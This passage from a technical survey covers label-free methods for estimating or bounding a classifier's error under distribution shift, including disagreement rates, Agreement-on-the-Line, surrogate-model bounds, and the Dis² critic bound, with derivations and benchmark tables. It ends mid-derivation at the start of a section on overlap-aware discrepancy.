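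Suppose each of 1,000 leaves is either healthy or blighted, and 80% of runs label each leaf healthy. If the ensemble is calibrated, 800 of the leaves are healthy. A run mislabels 20% of the healthy leaves and 80% of the blighted ones, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two runs disagree when one labels a leaf healthy and the other labels it blighted, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The error and disagreement rates match overall but differ within each class. Both rates describe single runs, whereas a majority vote would label every leaf healthy and be wrong on only 20% of them.

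If the predictions stay the same but only 300 of the 1,000 leaves are healthy, the error rate rises to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The disagreement rate stays at 0.32 because it doesn't depend on the labels.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the result in a way that shows the effect of shared mistakes. If one writes each prediction as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, the expected disagreement rate equals the variance of the predictions across runs, and the expected error rate equals half the average squared distance from the true label. That average is the variance plus the squared bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over runs. So disagreement equals error exactly when the squared bias equals the variance. Both are 0.32 in the first leaf example, but in the second the squared bias is 0.92 while the variance is still 0.32. If a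 shift makes all runs wrong in the same way, it raises the bias without raising the variance, and disagreement underestimates the error.

Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated, so Jiang and colleagues also bound the mismatch. They pool the classes and define the class-aggregated calibration error as

$$\int_0^1 \Big| \sum_{c} \Pr\left[y^*(x) = c,\ q_c(x) = q\right] - q \sum_{c} \Pr\left[q_c(x) = q\right] \Big|\, dq.$$

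The gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the calibration error. The gap is given by the same integral, but with each term multiplied by $q$, which is at most 1, and with the absolute value taken only after integrating, so overconfidence at one level can offset underconfidence at another. Both differences make the bound loose. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the calibration error was between 0.044 and 0.101, three to four times the actual gaps.

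The theorem concerns the average over all pairs of runs, but in the experiments a single pair was usually enough because the disagreement rate varied little from pair to pair. Jiang and Baek describe the reason for this small variation as an open problem.

### Whether the match survives a shift

The theorem applies to the target as well as the source if the ensemble is calibrated on the target. If it is calibrated on both, the expected value of $\Delta(h,f)$ equals that of $\Delta(h,y^*)$, the equality needed to estimate the target error.

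Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of objects shown in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of networks on one style and measured disagreement and error on the others. When the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the twelve combinations of training and test styles. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The match was often worse for networks that started from random weights. This was unexpected because pre-training gives both networks the same starting features, which might have made them agree too much.

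Nothing in the unlabelled data identifies the three exceptions. This is the core of Kirsch and Gal's (2022) objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They call the argument circular because checking calibration on the target requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. They also point out that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's own confidence values predict, so an overconfident ensemble will disagree too little.

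Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed instead of checked. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those on which they disagreed more. Calibration error grew on both datasets and was larger overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern with ImageNet and PACS. The bound is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when people most need an error estimate.

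Jiang and colleagues largely accept this. In the final version of their paper, which they revised after seeing a preprint of the note, they say they don't know when to expect good calibration and that checking it with labels would defeat the purpose. They argue that calibration seems safe to assume on data from the source distribution, but this doesn't help after a shift.

Disagreement may still be useful even though the objection defeats the guarantee. In Kirsch and Gal's own experiments, the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate even as calibration got worse, and the gap between the two rates levelled off. One could correct for a roughly constant gap if one could estimate it without labels.

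### Fitting a line through many models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses many models to estimate the relationship between source and target, instead of assuming that disagreement equals error. It builds on a finding by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). When many models' target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy, the points often lie almost exactly on a line, at least after both axes are rescaled with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The rescaling stretches the ends of each axis, so the step from 98% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 51%.

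Drawing that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues noticed that the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks lie on almost the same line, which takes none. Write $z_D(h) = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \epsilon_D(h))$ for a model's rescaled accuracy and $z_D(h,f) = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \epsilon_D(h,f))$ for a pair's rescaled agreement. The two lines are

$$z_T(h) = a\, z_S(h) + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_T(h,f) = a\, z_S(h,f) + b,$$

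with roughly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. When the accuracies don't lie on a line, the agreement rates usually don't either.

The simpler of their two algorithms, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure the source and target agreement of every pair of models.
2. Fit a line to the rescaled rates to get $a$ and $b$.
3. Put each model's source accuracy, measured on labelled source data, into the first equation.

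For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has $z_S(h) = 1.645$, so its estimated $z_T(h)$ is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 88.3%. The true accuracy line, with slope 0.834 and intercept −0.228, gives 87.4%.

ALine-S uses a model's own target predictions only through the fitted line. The second algorithm, ALine-D, uses them directly. It averages the accuracy equation over two models and replaces $b$ with the value implied by that pair's own agreement:

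$$\frac{z_T(h) + z_T(f)}{2} = z_T(h,f) + a\left(\frac{z_S(h) + z_S(f)}{2} - z_S(h,f)\right).$$

Everything on the right can be measured without target labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so 50 models give 1,225 equations with 50 unknown target accuracies, which ALine-D estimates by least squares. ALine-D needs at least three models. These can be copies of one network saved at different stages of training, though the estimates are then slightly worse.

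Baek and colleagues tested at least 150 networks on most shifts. In the table below, $R^2$ measures how closely the agreement rates follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The other columns give the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points. The rival method, by Garg and colleagues, chooses a confidence threshold on source data and counts the target inputs whose confidence exceeds it. In the last column, the estimate of accuracy is the agreement rate itself.

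| Target data | $R^2$ of agreement | ALine-D | Garg and colleagues | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected images) | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
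| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Raw agreement was off by several points on every shift, so fitting the line helps. On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, and ALine-D's error rose to about 5 points. It still did better than most other methods, although one based on average confidence had a slightly lower error on iWildCam, 4.46 points.

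The method's practical advantage is that users can tell from a low $R^2$, without any labels, that the estimates may be poor. But a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement and accuracy lines both fit almost perfectly but differ from each other. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on the target, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. The warning also applies only to neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, agreement often followed a line, but its slope and intercept didn't match those for accuracy.

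### When the line exists

Agreement-on-the-line also covers pairs of networks with different designs, whose disagreement doesn't equal their error, so no calibration theorem explains it. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simpler case that permits exact formulas. The model is a two-layer network that predicts a number. Its first layer has $N$ fixed random features, and training on $n$ examples adjusts only the second layer. The inputs follow a normal distribution whose covariance changes between $S$ and $T$. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions.

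As the number of examples, features and input dimensions grow together, the relationship depends on how the two models differ and on how large they are:

- If the models have different random features and more features than training examples ($N > n$), and training uses no penalty on large weights, target disagreement is exactly a linear function of source disagreement as $N$ varies.
- Adding such a penalty makes the relationship only approximately linear.
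- If the models share their random features and differ only in their training examples, there is no line.
- With fewer features than examples, there is no line either.

Where disagreement follows an exact line, error follows a line with the same slope. The intercepts can differ, however, and an error estimate that uses the disagreement line's intercept would then be off even with unlimited data.

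Lee and colleagues also ran their model on real images, including artificially corrupted photographs and the Camelyon17 tissue slides. Disagreement followed a line on every dataset, but error showed no clear line on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet photographs or on Camelyon17, so a line in disagreement doesn't guarantee one in error. They attribute this to a change in how labels depend on inputs, which affects error but not disagreement. Baek and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement between deep networks also failed to follow a line on Camelyon17. The two studies used very different models, so neither result refutes the other.

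### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, often with only light further training, called fine-tuning. Agreement methods are hard to apply to these models because two fine-tuned versions of the same one may keep agreeing on target data as their accuracy falls, since most of their weights are identical or nearly so.

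*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares fine-tuned models that differ in the random starting weights of the final layer, the order of the fine-tuning data, or the subset of data used. Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the agreement rates still followed a line, but it lay too close to the diagonal, where target and source agreement are equal, so the resulting accuracy estimates were too optimistic. For the image model CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of ALine-D, as a percentage of the true accuracy, was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with random data order and 35.9% with random subsets.

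Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models, with at most 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on passages from other sources. The models' scores lay on a single line despite their different pre-training data, and their agreement rates followed the same line. On Reddit passages, the average error was 3.6% for ALine-D and 19.1% for the confidence-threshold method. The comparison left out shifts on which agreement didn't follow a line closely. On ImageNetV2, the confidence-threshold method did better, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4% for ALine-D.

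The method was unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning, which is how people use many language models. The study also didn't cover long generated answers, for which agreement is harder to define.

Agreement between models can also help choose a model without target labels. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares ways to rank pre-trained networks for recognising white blood cells in images from new equipment. One score multiplies a network's source accuracy by the ratio of its target agreement to its source agreement. Its average rank correlation with true performance was 0.88, against 0.27 for source accuracy alone. The test images contained equal numbers of each cell type. A score based on the spread of a network's predicted classes did just as well on those images but failed consistently when some cell types became much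 more common. The agreement scores have not been tested under that change.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a second model

All the methods so far produce estimates, which can be too low. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use an ordinary second model to get an upper bound. They call it a "surrogate", but it is a model and has nothing to do with surrogate losses. The bound rests on the triangle inequality for disagreement:

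$$\epsilon_D(h) \le \epsilon_D(f) + \epsilon_D(h,f).$$

Large neural networks are hard to certify, meaning that most provable bounds on their error are too high to be useful. This approach uses an $f$ that is easier to certify and makes nearly the same predictions as $h$. For example, $f$ might be a heavily compressed network, or one trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest.

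The disagreement rate comes from $m$ unlabelled inputs that neither model saw in training. If the models disagree on $k$ of them, the bound uses the largest rate $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer disagreements is at least $\delta$. With 40 disagreements in 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is about 5.7%. If a separate certificate limits the error of $f$ to 3%, the error of $h$ is at most 3% + 5.7% = 8.7%. This holds unless one of the two limits fails, which has a probability of at most 2% if each has $\delta = 0.01$.

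When $f$ was trained on a random part of the data, the bound was 1.8% for a network that reads handwritten digits and 17.4% for one trained on CIFAR-10. Their actual test errors were 0.5% and 5.8%. An older bound that also applies to unmodified networks gave 87% and 91%, and another exceeded 100% by many orders of magnitude. The new bound gets looser when $f$ is a poor match for $h$. With a compressed $f$ on CIFAR-10, the certificate for $f$ was 20.2%, and adding its disagreement with $h$ raised the total to 35.1%.

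The guarantee for $h$ doesn't survive a shift. Bazinet and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. The triangle inequality itself holds on $T$, and target inputs are enough to measure $\epsilon_T(h,f)$, but the certificate for $f$ covers only its source error. Writing the target error of $f$ as its source error plus a discrepancy gives

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(f) + \epsilon_T(h,f) + \Delta(f, y^*).$$

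The last term is unknown for the same reason as $\Delta(h,y^*)$, and leaving it out can make the error estimate far too low. Suppose $f$, a compressed copy of the leaf classifier, has a certified source error of 1% and disagrees with the original on 2% of field photographs. The first two terms add up to 3%, but the original is wrong on 71% of the field photographs.

A weaker guarantee holds even when neither model has a certificate. By the triangle inequality, the error rates of two models can differ by at most the rate at which the models disagree. Bazinet and colleagues use this to check models after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. For 4-bit versions of two language models that classify product reviews, they could bound the increase in error at about 2 percentage points. The same calculation is valid on the target if the unlabelled inputs come from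 $T$. Someone putting a smaller version of the leaf classifier on a phone could use unlabelled field photographs to bound how much worse it is than the original, but not the error of the original itself.

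## Bounding target error with a critic trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg put an upper limit on the target error of $h$ by training a critic $f$ to agree with $h$ on source inputs and disagree with it on as many target inputs as possible. They call the method Dis², short for disagreement discrepancy. The critic's predictions stand in for true labels that are unfavourable to $h$. If training can't produce a critic that disagrees with $h$ much more often on the target than on the source, the true labels probably don't disagree with $h$ much more often there either, since nobody chose them to make $h$ fail.

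### What the method assumes

The target error equals $\epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$, and only the discrepancy with the truth is unknown. Dis² puts the critic's discrepancy in its place. The result is an upper bound if

$$\Delta(h, y^*) \le \Delta(h, f).$$

For the leaf classifier, whose error rose by 71.2 percentage points in the field, the critic would need a discrepancy of at least 0.712.

Rosenfeld and Garg first state a weaker assumption, that $f^*$, the critic with the largest discrepancy in the hypothesis class, has at least as large a discrepancy as $y^*$. This holds if $y^*$ belongs to the class. But nobody can find $f^*$ in practice, so the bound relies on the stronger assumption above, which concerns the critic that training produces. That critic can have a smaller discrepancy than $f^*$ because the surrogate loss only approximates the count of disagreements, or because the training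 sample is small. For example, if $\Delta(h, y^*)$ is 0.25, $\Delta(h, f^*)$ is 0.30 and the trained critic reaches only 0.22, the weaker assumption holds and the stronger one fails.

A simple critic can have a larger discrepancy than a complicated truth without resembling it, because on the target $y^*$ differs from $h$ only where $h$ is wrong, whereas a critic may differ from $h$ anywhere. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which compute each class score as a weighted sum of the network's features (the numbers in its last hidden layer) or of its logits. They cite earlier evidence that linear functions of such features can stay accurate after large shifts, so the class may contain a function close to $y^*$. In the preprint of their paper, they express the idea as a principle. If $h$ would have a low target error under every reasonably simple labelling that roughly fits the source labels,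 then its error is more likely to be low than the truth is to be very complex.

This assumption of simplicity can be wrong. In the earlier example of circles and squares, no linear critic has a discrepancy above 0.5 with the classifier that uses the vertical line, so the bound would be about 50% even if the crossed labels were correct and the classifier were wrong on every target input. In the example of interleaved points on a line, with thresholds as critics, the bound would be close to 0% under both labellings, although the error is 100% under one of them.

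The assumption is also equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, because adding $\epsilon_S(h)$ to both sides of the inequality gives $\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, f)$. Rosenfeld and Garg point this out, and it is why their title includes "(Almost) Provable". They prove only the step from samples to whole distributions. Still, people can think about the assumption in advance and recognise some situations in which it is likely to fail, which is harder to do for a condition such as calibration on the target.

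### The bound and its proof

Set aside $n_S$ labelled source inputs and $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training either model, and write hats over the rates measured on them. Under the assumption, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h, f) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}.$$

The assumption gives $\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) - \epsilon_S(h,f) + \epsilon_T(h,f)$, so it remains to show that the measured version of the right-hand side is unlikely to be much too low. Rosenfeld and Garg write it as one sum over all the held-out inputs. A source input contributes

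- $1/n_S$ if $h$ is wrong and the critic agrees with it,
- $-1/n_S$ if $h$ is right and the critic disagrees with it,
- 0 otherwise.

If $h$ is wrong and the critic disagrees with it, the input counts once as an error and once as a disagreement, and the two cancel. A target input contributes $1/n_T$ if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. The expected value of the sum equals the right-hand side of the inequality.

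Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a sum can stray. If independent variables each lie in an interval of width $w_i$, the probability that their sum falls short of its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2 / \sum_i w_i^2)$. The widths are $2/n_S$ for source inputs and $1/n_T$ for target inputs, so the squares add up to $4/n_S + 1/n_T$. Setting the probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

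$$t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{n_S} + \frac{1}{n_T}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

which is the last term of the bound.

Suppose $h$ has a 10% error rate on 5,000 held-out source inputs. The critic disagrees with it on 3% of those inputs and on 25% of 5,000 held-out target inputs, so the measured discrepancy is 0.22. With $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is 0.048, and the upper bound on target error is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.048 = 0.368, or about 37%. The true error could be far lower, because a large discrepancy shows only that some simple labelling would make $h$ that inaccurate.

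Labelled source inputs reduce the sampling term more than unlabelled target inputs do, because each source input can change the sum by twice as much. Increasing the source inputs from 5,000 to 20,000 lowers the term to 0.030, while the same increase in target inputs lowers it only to 0.044. But the term stays large when the target sample is very small. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested had only 68 target inputs, which makes the term about 0.19 even with 5,000 source inputs.

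With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term is 0.039, compared with about 9.7 in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Dis² needs accurate measurements for only one model and one critic, both fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data.

Dis² also omits the unknown quantity $\lambda$ from the older bound, because it assumes that one labelling is correct on both distributions. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) derive a version in which the correct labels may differ between the distributions. This version includes $\lambda$ as an extra term, which they drop in their experiments because measuring it would require target labels.

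### Training and choosing the critic

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network and compute its features or logits for the source and target inputs.
2. Split both sets of inputs into a part for training the critic and a held-out part.
3. Train a linear critic, using cross-entropy to pull it towards the predictions of $h$ on the source and a disagreement loss to push it away from them on the target.
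4. Repeat this from several random starts and with several settings, and keep the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy.
5. Measure the source error of $h$ and the critic's discrepancy on held-out data, and put them into the bound.

Only the last step uses labels, and only source labels. Mishra and Liu, who followed the same procedure, trained 30 critics for each dataset.

Measuring the discrepancy on held-out data makes the bound much lower. In one set of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the average discrepancy was 0.83 on the inputs used to train the critics and 0.33 on new ones, because the critics had largely memorised which training inputs came from the target. A bound based on the training figure would almost always be too high to be useful.

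Extra restarts can loosen the bound but not make it less valid. Choosing the largest of many measured discrepancies is normally bad statistical practice because chance tends to inflate the maximum, but here inflation only raises an upper bound. If any candidate satisfies the assumption, the bound computed from it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the bound computed from the largest discrepancy is at least as high.

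### How much freedom to give the critic

A larger hypothesis class makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound. If the class contained only $h$, the discrepancy would be 0 and the bound would be the source error plus the sampling term. A class flexible enough to separate source from target perfectly could contain a critic that agrees with $h$ everywhere on the source and disagrees with it everywhere on the target. The bound would then be at least 100%, whatever the true error.

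Rosenfeld and Garg compared critics that read the features with critics that read the logits. Their tests on VisDA used a ResNet-50, which gives each image 2,048 features but only 12 logits, one per class. A linear critic therefore has 24,576 weights on the features and 144 on the logits. Because the logits are linear functions of the features, every linear critic on the logits is equivalent to some linear critic on the features, so the largest discrepancy on the logits can't exceed the largest on the features.

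They expected the logits to be enough because networks trained by gradient descent tend to use few independent directions in feature space, often not many more than the number of classes. In their tests, switching from features to logits roughly halved the average gap between the bound and the true error, and the bound still held almost every time. Later figures for Dis² in this report are for logits unless features are specified.

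They also tried shrinking the class step by step by keeping fewer of the features' principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. They went from all of the components down to 1 in 128. The bounds fell as the number of components fell and eventually became too low on many shifts, but the bound itself doesn't show when this happens.

The validity score is an attempt to detect that point without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg noticed that a critic with plenty of features quickly reaches its highest agreement with $h$ on the source, while a critic with too few gets there slowly and with reversals. Let $a_i$ be the source agreement after the $i$-th pass through the training data, and let $m$ be the pass with the highest agreement. The score is

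$$\frac{a_m}{a_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} |a_i - a_{i-1}|}.$$

If agreement goes from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.97, the score is 0.97 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 1. If it goes from 0.6 to 0.8, back to 0.7 and up to 0.9, the score is 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.82. The formula penalises only reversals, so a slow but steady rise also scores 1, and the score does not measure speed, which is half of the pattern it was based on.

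Across many shifts and numbers of components, a higher score roughly corresponded to a looser bound that was more likely to hold. One can therefore compute bounds with progressively fewer components and keep those that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the average gap between bound and true error was 14 percentage points and 96% of the bounds held, compared with 15 points and 99% for the ordinary logit version. With a threshold of 0.8, the average gap was 10 points and 73% of the bounds held. This is no better than leaving the sampling term out of the logit version, which gave an average gap of 9 points with 76% of the bounds holding. Rosenfeld and Garg say the formula was the first they tried and expect that others could improve it greatly.

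### Results on 11 image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 image benchmarks with several kinds of shift:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs with artificial corruptions, and newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs.
- Four BREEDS datasets, in which source and target contain different kinds of object from the same broad class.
- FMoW satellite images from later years, and Camelyon17 tissue images from other hospitals.
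- OfficeHome, DomainNet and VisDA, in which the style changes, for example from computer-rendered objects to photographs.

They trained the networks in five ways, one of which was ordinary training on labelled source data. The other four also used unlabelled target images. FixMatch trains a network on its own confident predictions for target images, and BN-adapt recomputes the network's internal normalisation from target data. DANN and CDAN are domain-adversarial methods, which train the features so that a second network can't distinguish source images from target images.

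The next table covers the three methods that are not domain-adversarial. Coverage is the share of tested shifts on which the predicted error was at least as large as the true error. The average gap is the mean absolute difference between predicted and true error. The last column gives this average for only the predictions that were too low. All Dis² figures except those in the last row use $\delta = 0.01$.

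| Method | Coverage | Average gap (points) | Average gap when too low (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Drop in average confidence | 16.7% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Confidence threshold (ATC) | 28.9% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Optimal transport (COT) | 25.5% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Dis², features | 100% | 28.1 | none |
| Dis², logits | 98.9% | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 | 7.7 |

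ATC is Garg and colleagues' confidence-threshold method. COT measures how far the network's probabilities on the target data would have to move to match the labels in the source data. On average, both come much closer to the true error than Dis² does. But their coverage is below 30%, compared with about 50% for an estimator that is too high as often as too low, so they usually underestimate the error. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that this underestimation grew with the true error. Dis²'s bound fell below the true error in only about one case in 90, by a tenth of a percentage point. Its bounds remained informative even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 points, about as much as the leaf classifier's did.

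Comparing a bound with estimates that weren't designed as bounds is a little unfair, so Rosenfeld and Garg also made the estimators more cautious by adding a constant to each predicted error. They chose the constant to give 95% coverage across all but one of the datasets, then tested it on the remaining one. ATC then reached 94.4% coverage with an average gap of 15.0 points. Dis² had the same average gap and 98.9% coverage. Much of the difference in coverage therefore comes from caution, which any method can add. When ATC still failed, it underestimated the error by 8.8 points on average, much more than Dis² did. Choosing the constant also requires labelled target data from other shifts, which Dis² doesn't need.

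The last row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that the assumption holds on these shifts. Without the sampling term, the bound was too low on about a quarter of them, by 7.7 points on average. Random variation in small samples could explain this, but so could critics that were slightly too weak. In the earlier example, the critic reached only 0.22 when the true value was 0.25, so the assumption fails, but a sampling term of 0.048 keeps the bound valid. High coverage therefore doesn't show that the assumption holds, because the sampling term can make up for its failure, and that term shrinks as the samples grow.

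The bound should also fail at a rate of at most $\delta$. In Rosenfeld and Garg's results, the failure rate stayed at or below $\delta$ for values of $\delta$ up to 0.2. Marchant and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code on 130 combinations of shift and model, and found failure rates above $\delta$ when $\delta$ was small. They found the same with a different disagreement loss. Their combinations included networks trained with DANN and CDAN, which may account for some of the excess failures.

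### Why domain-adversarial training undermines the bound

The coverage of Dis² on logits fell from 98.9% to 75% with DANN and CDAN. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the bound to be less reliable for these methods, because domain-adversarial training suppresses the signal the critic depends on.

A critic with a large discrepancy can be used to tell source from target. Guess "source" where $h$ and $f$ agree, and "target" where they disagree. On equal numbers of inputs from each distribution, the accuracy of this rule is

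$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1 - \epsilon_S(h,f)) + \epsilon_T(h,f)\right] = \frac{1 + \Delta(h,f)}{2}.$$

A discrepancy of 0.22 gives an accuracy of 61%. Domain-adversarial training changes the features until rules of this kind do little better than guessing. If no such rule is more than 55% accurate after this training, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10.

The training doesn't limit $\Delta(h, y^*)$ in the same way, because it never uses the target labels. Suppose $h$ has 10% source error and 50% target error. Its discrepancy with the truth is 0.40, but if the critics' discrepancy is limited to 0.10 and the sampling term is 0.048, the bound is at most about 25%. In Chuang and colleagues' extreme case, where the features match perfectly but the classes are paired wrongly, every critic would have a discrepancy of 0 and $h$ would be wrong on every target example.

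When the bound was too low on these networks, it fell short by 4.8 points on average, compared with 9.7 for ATC. Critics on the full features still gave valid bounds on every shift, with an average gap of 19.2 points. For logits, the average gap improved from 14.9 to 9.5 points even though the bounds became less reliable, so average gap alone would misleadingly suggest that domain-adversarial training suits the method.

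The same reasoning applies to anything that makes target inputs look like source inputs to the critic. In a stress test, Marchant and colleagues did this by altering target images slightly to widen the gap between the true error and the bound. They conclude that the assumption may not always hold in practice. The argument that nobody chose the true labels to make $h$ fail does not apply when someone chooses the inputs for that purpose.

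### Checking the assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg describe two ways to check the assumption. One is the validity score, which uses no labels, so people can compute it before deployment. However, the score only correlates with how loose the bound is. It doesn't come with a probability of being right, and choosing a sensible threshold takes experience with labelled shifts.

The other check is a proper statistical test, but it requires labelled target inputs. If the assumption is false, the true target error is greater than $\epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,f)$. Repeating the Hoeffding argument in the opposite direction shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured target error then satisfies

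$$\hat\epsilon_T(h) > \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,f) - \sqrt{\frac{2(n_S + n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{n_S n_T}}.$$

A measured error at or below the right-hand side is therefore strong evidence that the assumption holds. The square root is larger than in the original bound because each labelled target input now contributes both an error and a disagreement, so one input can change the sum by twice as much. In the worked example, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the square root is 0.105 and the right-hand side is 0.10 + 0.22 − 0.105 = 0.215. A measured target error of 20% would be strong evidence for the assumption, while an error of 28% would be inconclusive, even though it is well below the bound of 37%.

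Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ to the networks without domain-adversarial training. They excluded shifts with fewer than 500 target inputs, a little over 20% of the total. The test confirmed the assumption on 55.7% of the remaining shifts for critics on features, but on only 25.7% for critics on logits, the version they recommend. It left the other shifts undecided in each case. In their introduction, they say they prove the assumption for more than half the datasets. This is true only of the feature version, whose bounds averaged 28 points above the true error, and only after excluding the small samples.

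An undecided result is not evidence against the assumption, and with enough labelled target inputs the test would show whether the assumption holds. But anyone with those labels can measure the target error directly and doesn't need a bound. The test is useful for learning from past shifts what kinds of network and data suit Dis², but it can't certify that the assumption will hold for the next shift. For the domain-adversarial networks, the coverage alone shows that the assumption must be false for some of them, because a failure rate of 25% where $\delta$ permits 1% can hardly be due to chance.

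### Newer estimators on similar shifts

Mishra and Liu reran Dis² and the estimators in the table above on mostly the same image shifts. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, Dis² on logits again had 98.9% coverage, with an average gap of 15.3 points. ATC had 28.6% coverage with a gap of 6.6 points, and COT had 25.3% coverage with a gap of 7.0 points. Their variant, which discounts disagreement where source and target overlap, narrowed the gap to 11.9 points, but coverage fell to 93.4%.

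Other recent work aims to estimate the error accurately rather than bound it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a foundation model that matches images to text descriptions. CLIP was trained on different data from $h$, so it is less likely to share the mistakes of $h$. The method first rescales CLIP's probabilities on the target to resemble those of $h$ as closely as possible. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model on each image. The estimated error is the share of images on which $h$ matches this average too poorly, judged by a cut-off chosen on source data.

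The tests included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FMoW and the four BREEDS datasets, which the Dis² experiments also used. Across all datasets, the estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best rival, a version of COT with a threshold. The method was the most accurate on only 6 of 18 datasets, and replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the average error to 7.32. Li and colleagues didn't compare the method with Dis². They also scored every method by its average absolute error, which treats an estimate 10 points too optimistic the same as one 10 points too pessimistic.

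Such averages depend heavily on the choice of shifts. *ALSA* (2025) proposes another estimator that works from a network's logits. On Office-31, a collection of images from three sources, ATC was off by 41.6 points, COT by 11.4 and the better version of the new method by 7.8. On a set of bird photographs with a different mix of backgrounds, ATC was off by 1.6 points. Without labels, a user could not have told from ATC's estimates whether the error was large or small.

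## Discounting disagreement where source and target overlap

The Dis² bound is usually well above the true error. Mishra and Liu attribute part of this gap to inputs that are common under both distributions. On such an input, the agreement loss pushes the critic towards the prediction of $h$, while the disagreement loss pushes it away. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), weakens the disagreement loss where source and target overlap.

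### The conflict on shared inputs

Suppose one kind of photograph makes up 10% of the source and 11% of the target. A critic that disagrees with $h$ on all of these photographs adds 0.11 to the target disagreement rate and 0.10 to the source rate, so the discrepancy rises by only 0.01.

The surrogate loss depends on them much more. Take two classes, and let $q$ be the critic's probability for the class that $h$ predicts. The agreement loss is $-\log q$, and the disagreement loss is $-\log(1-q)$, which is cross-entropy with the label flipped. Together, the photographs contribute

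$$-0.10\log q - 0.11\log(1-q).$$

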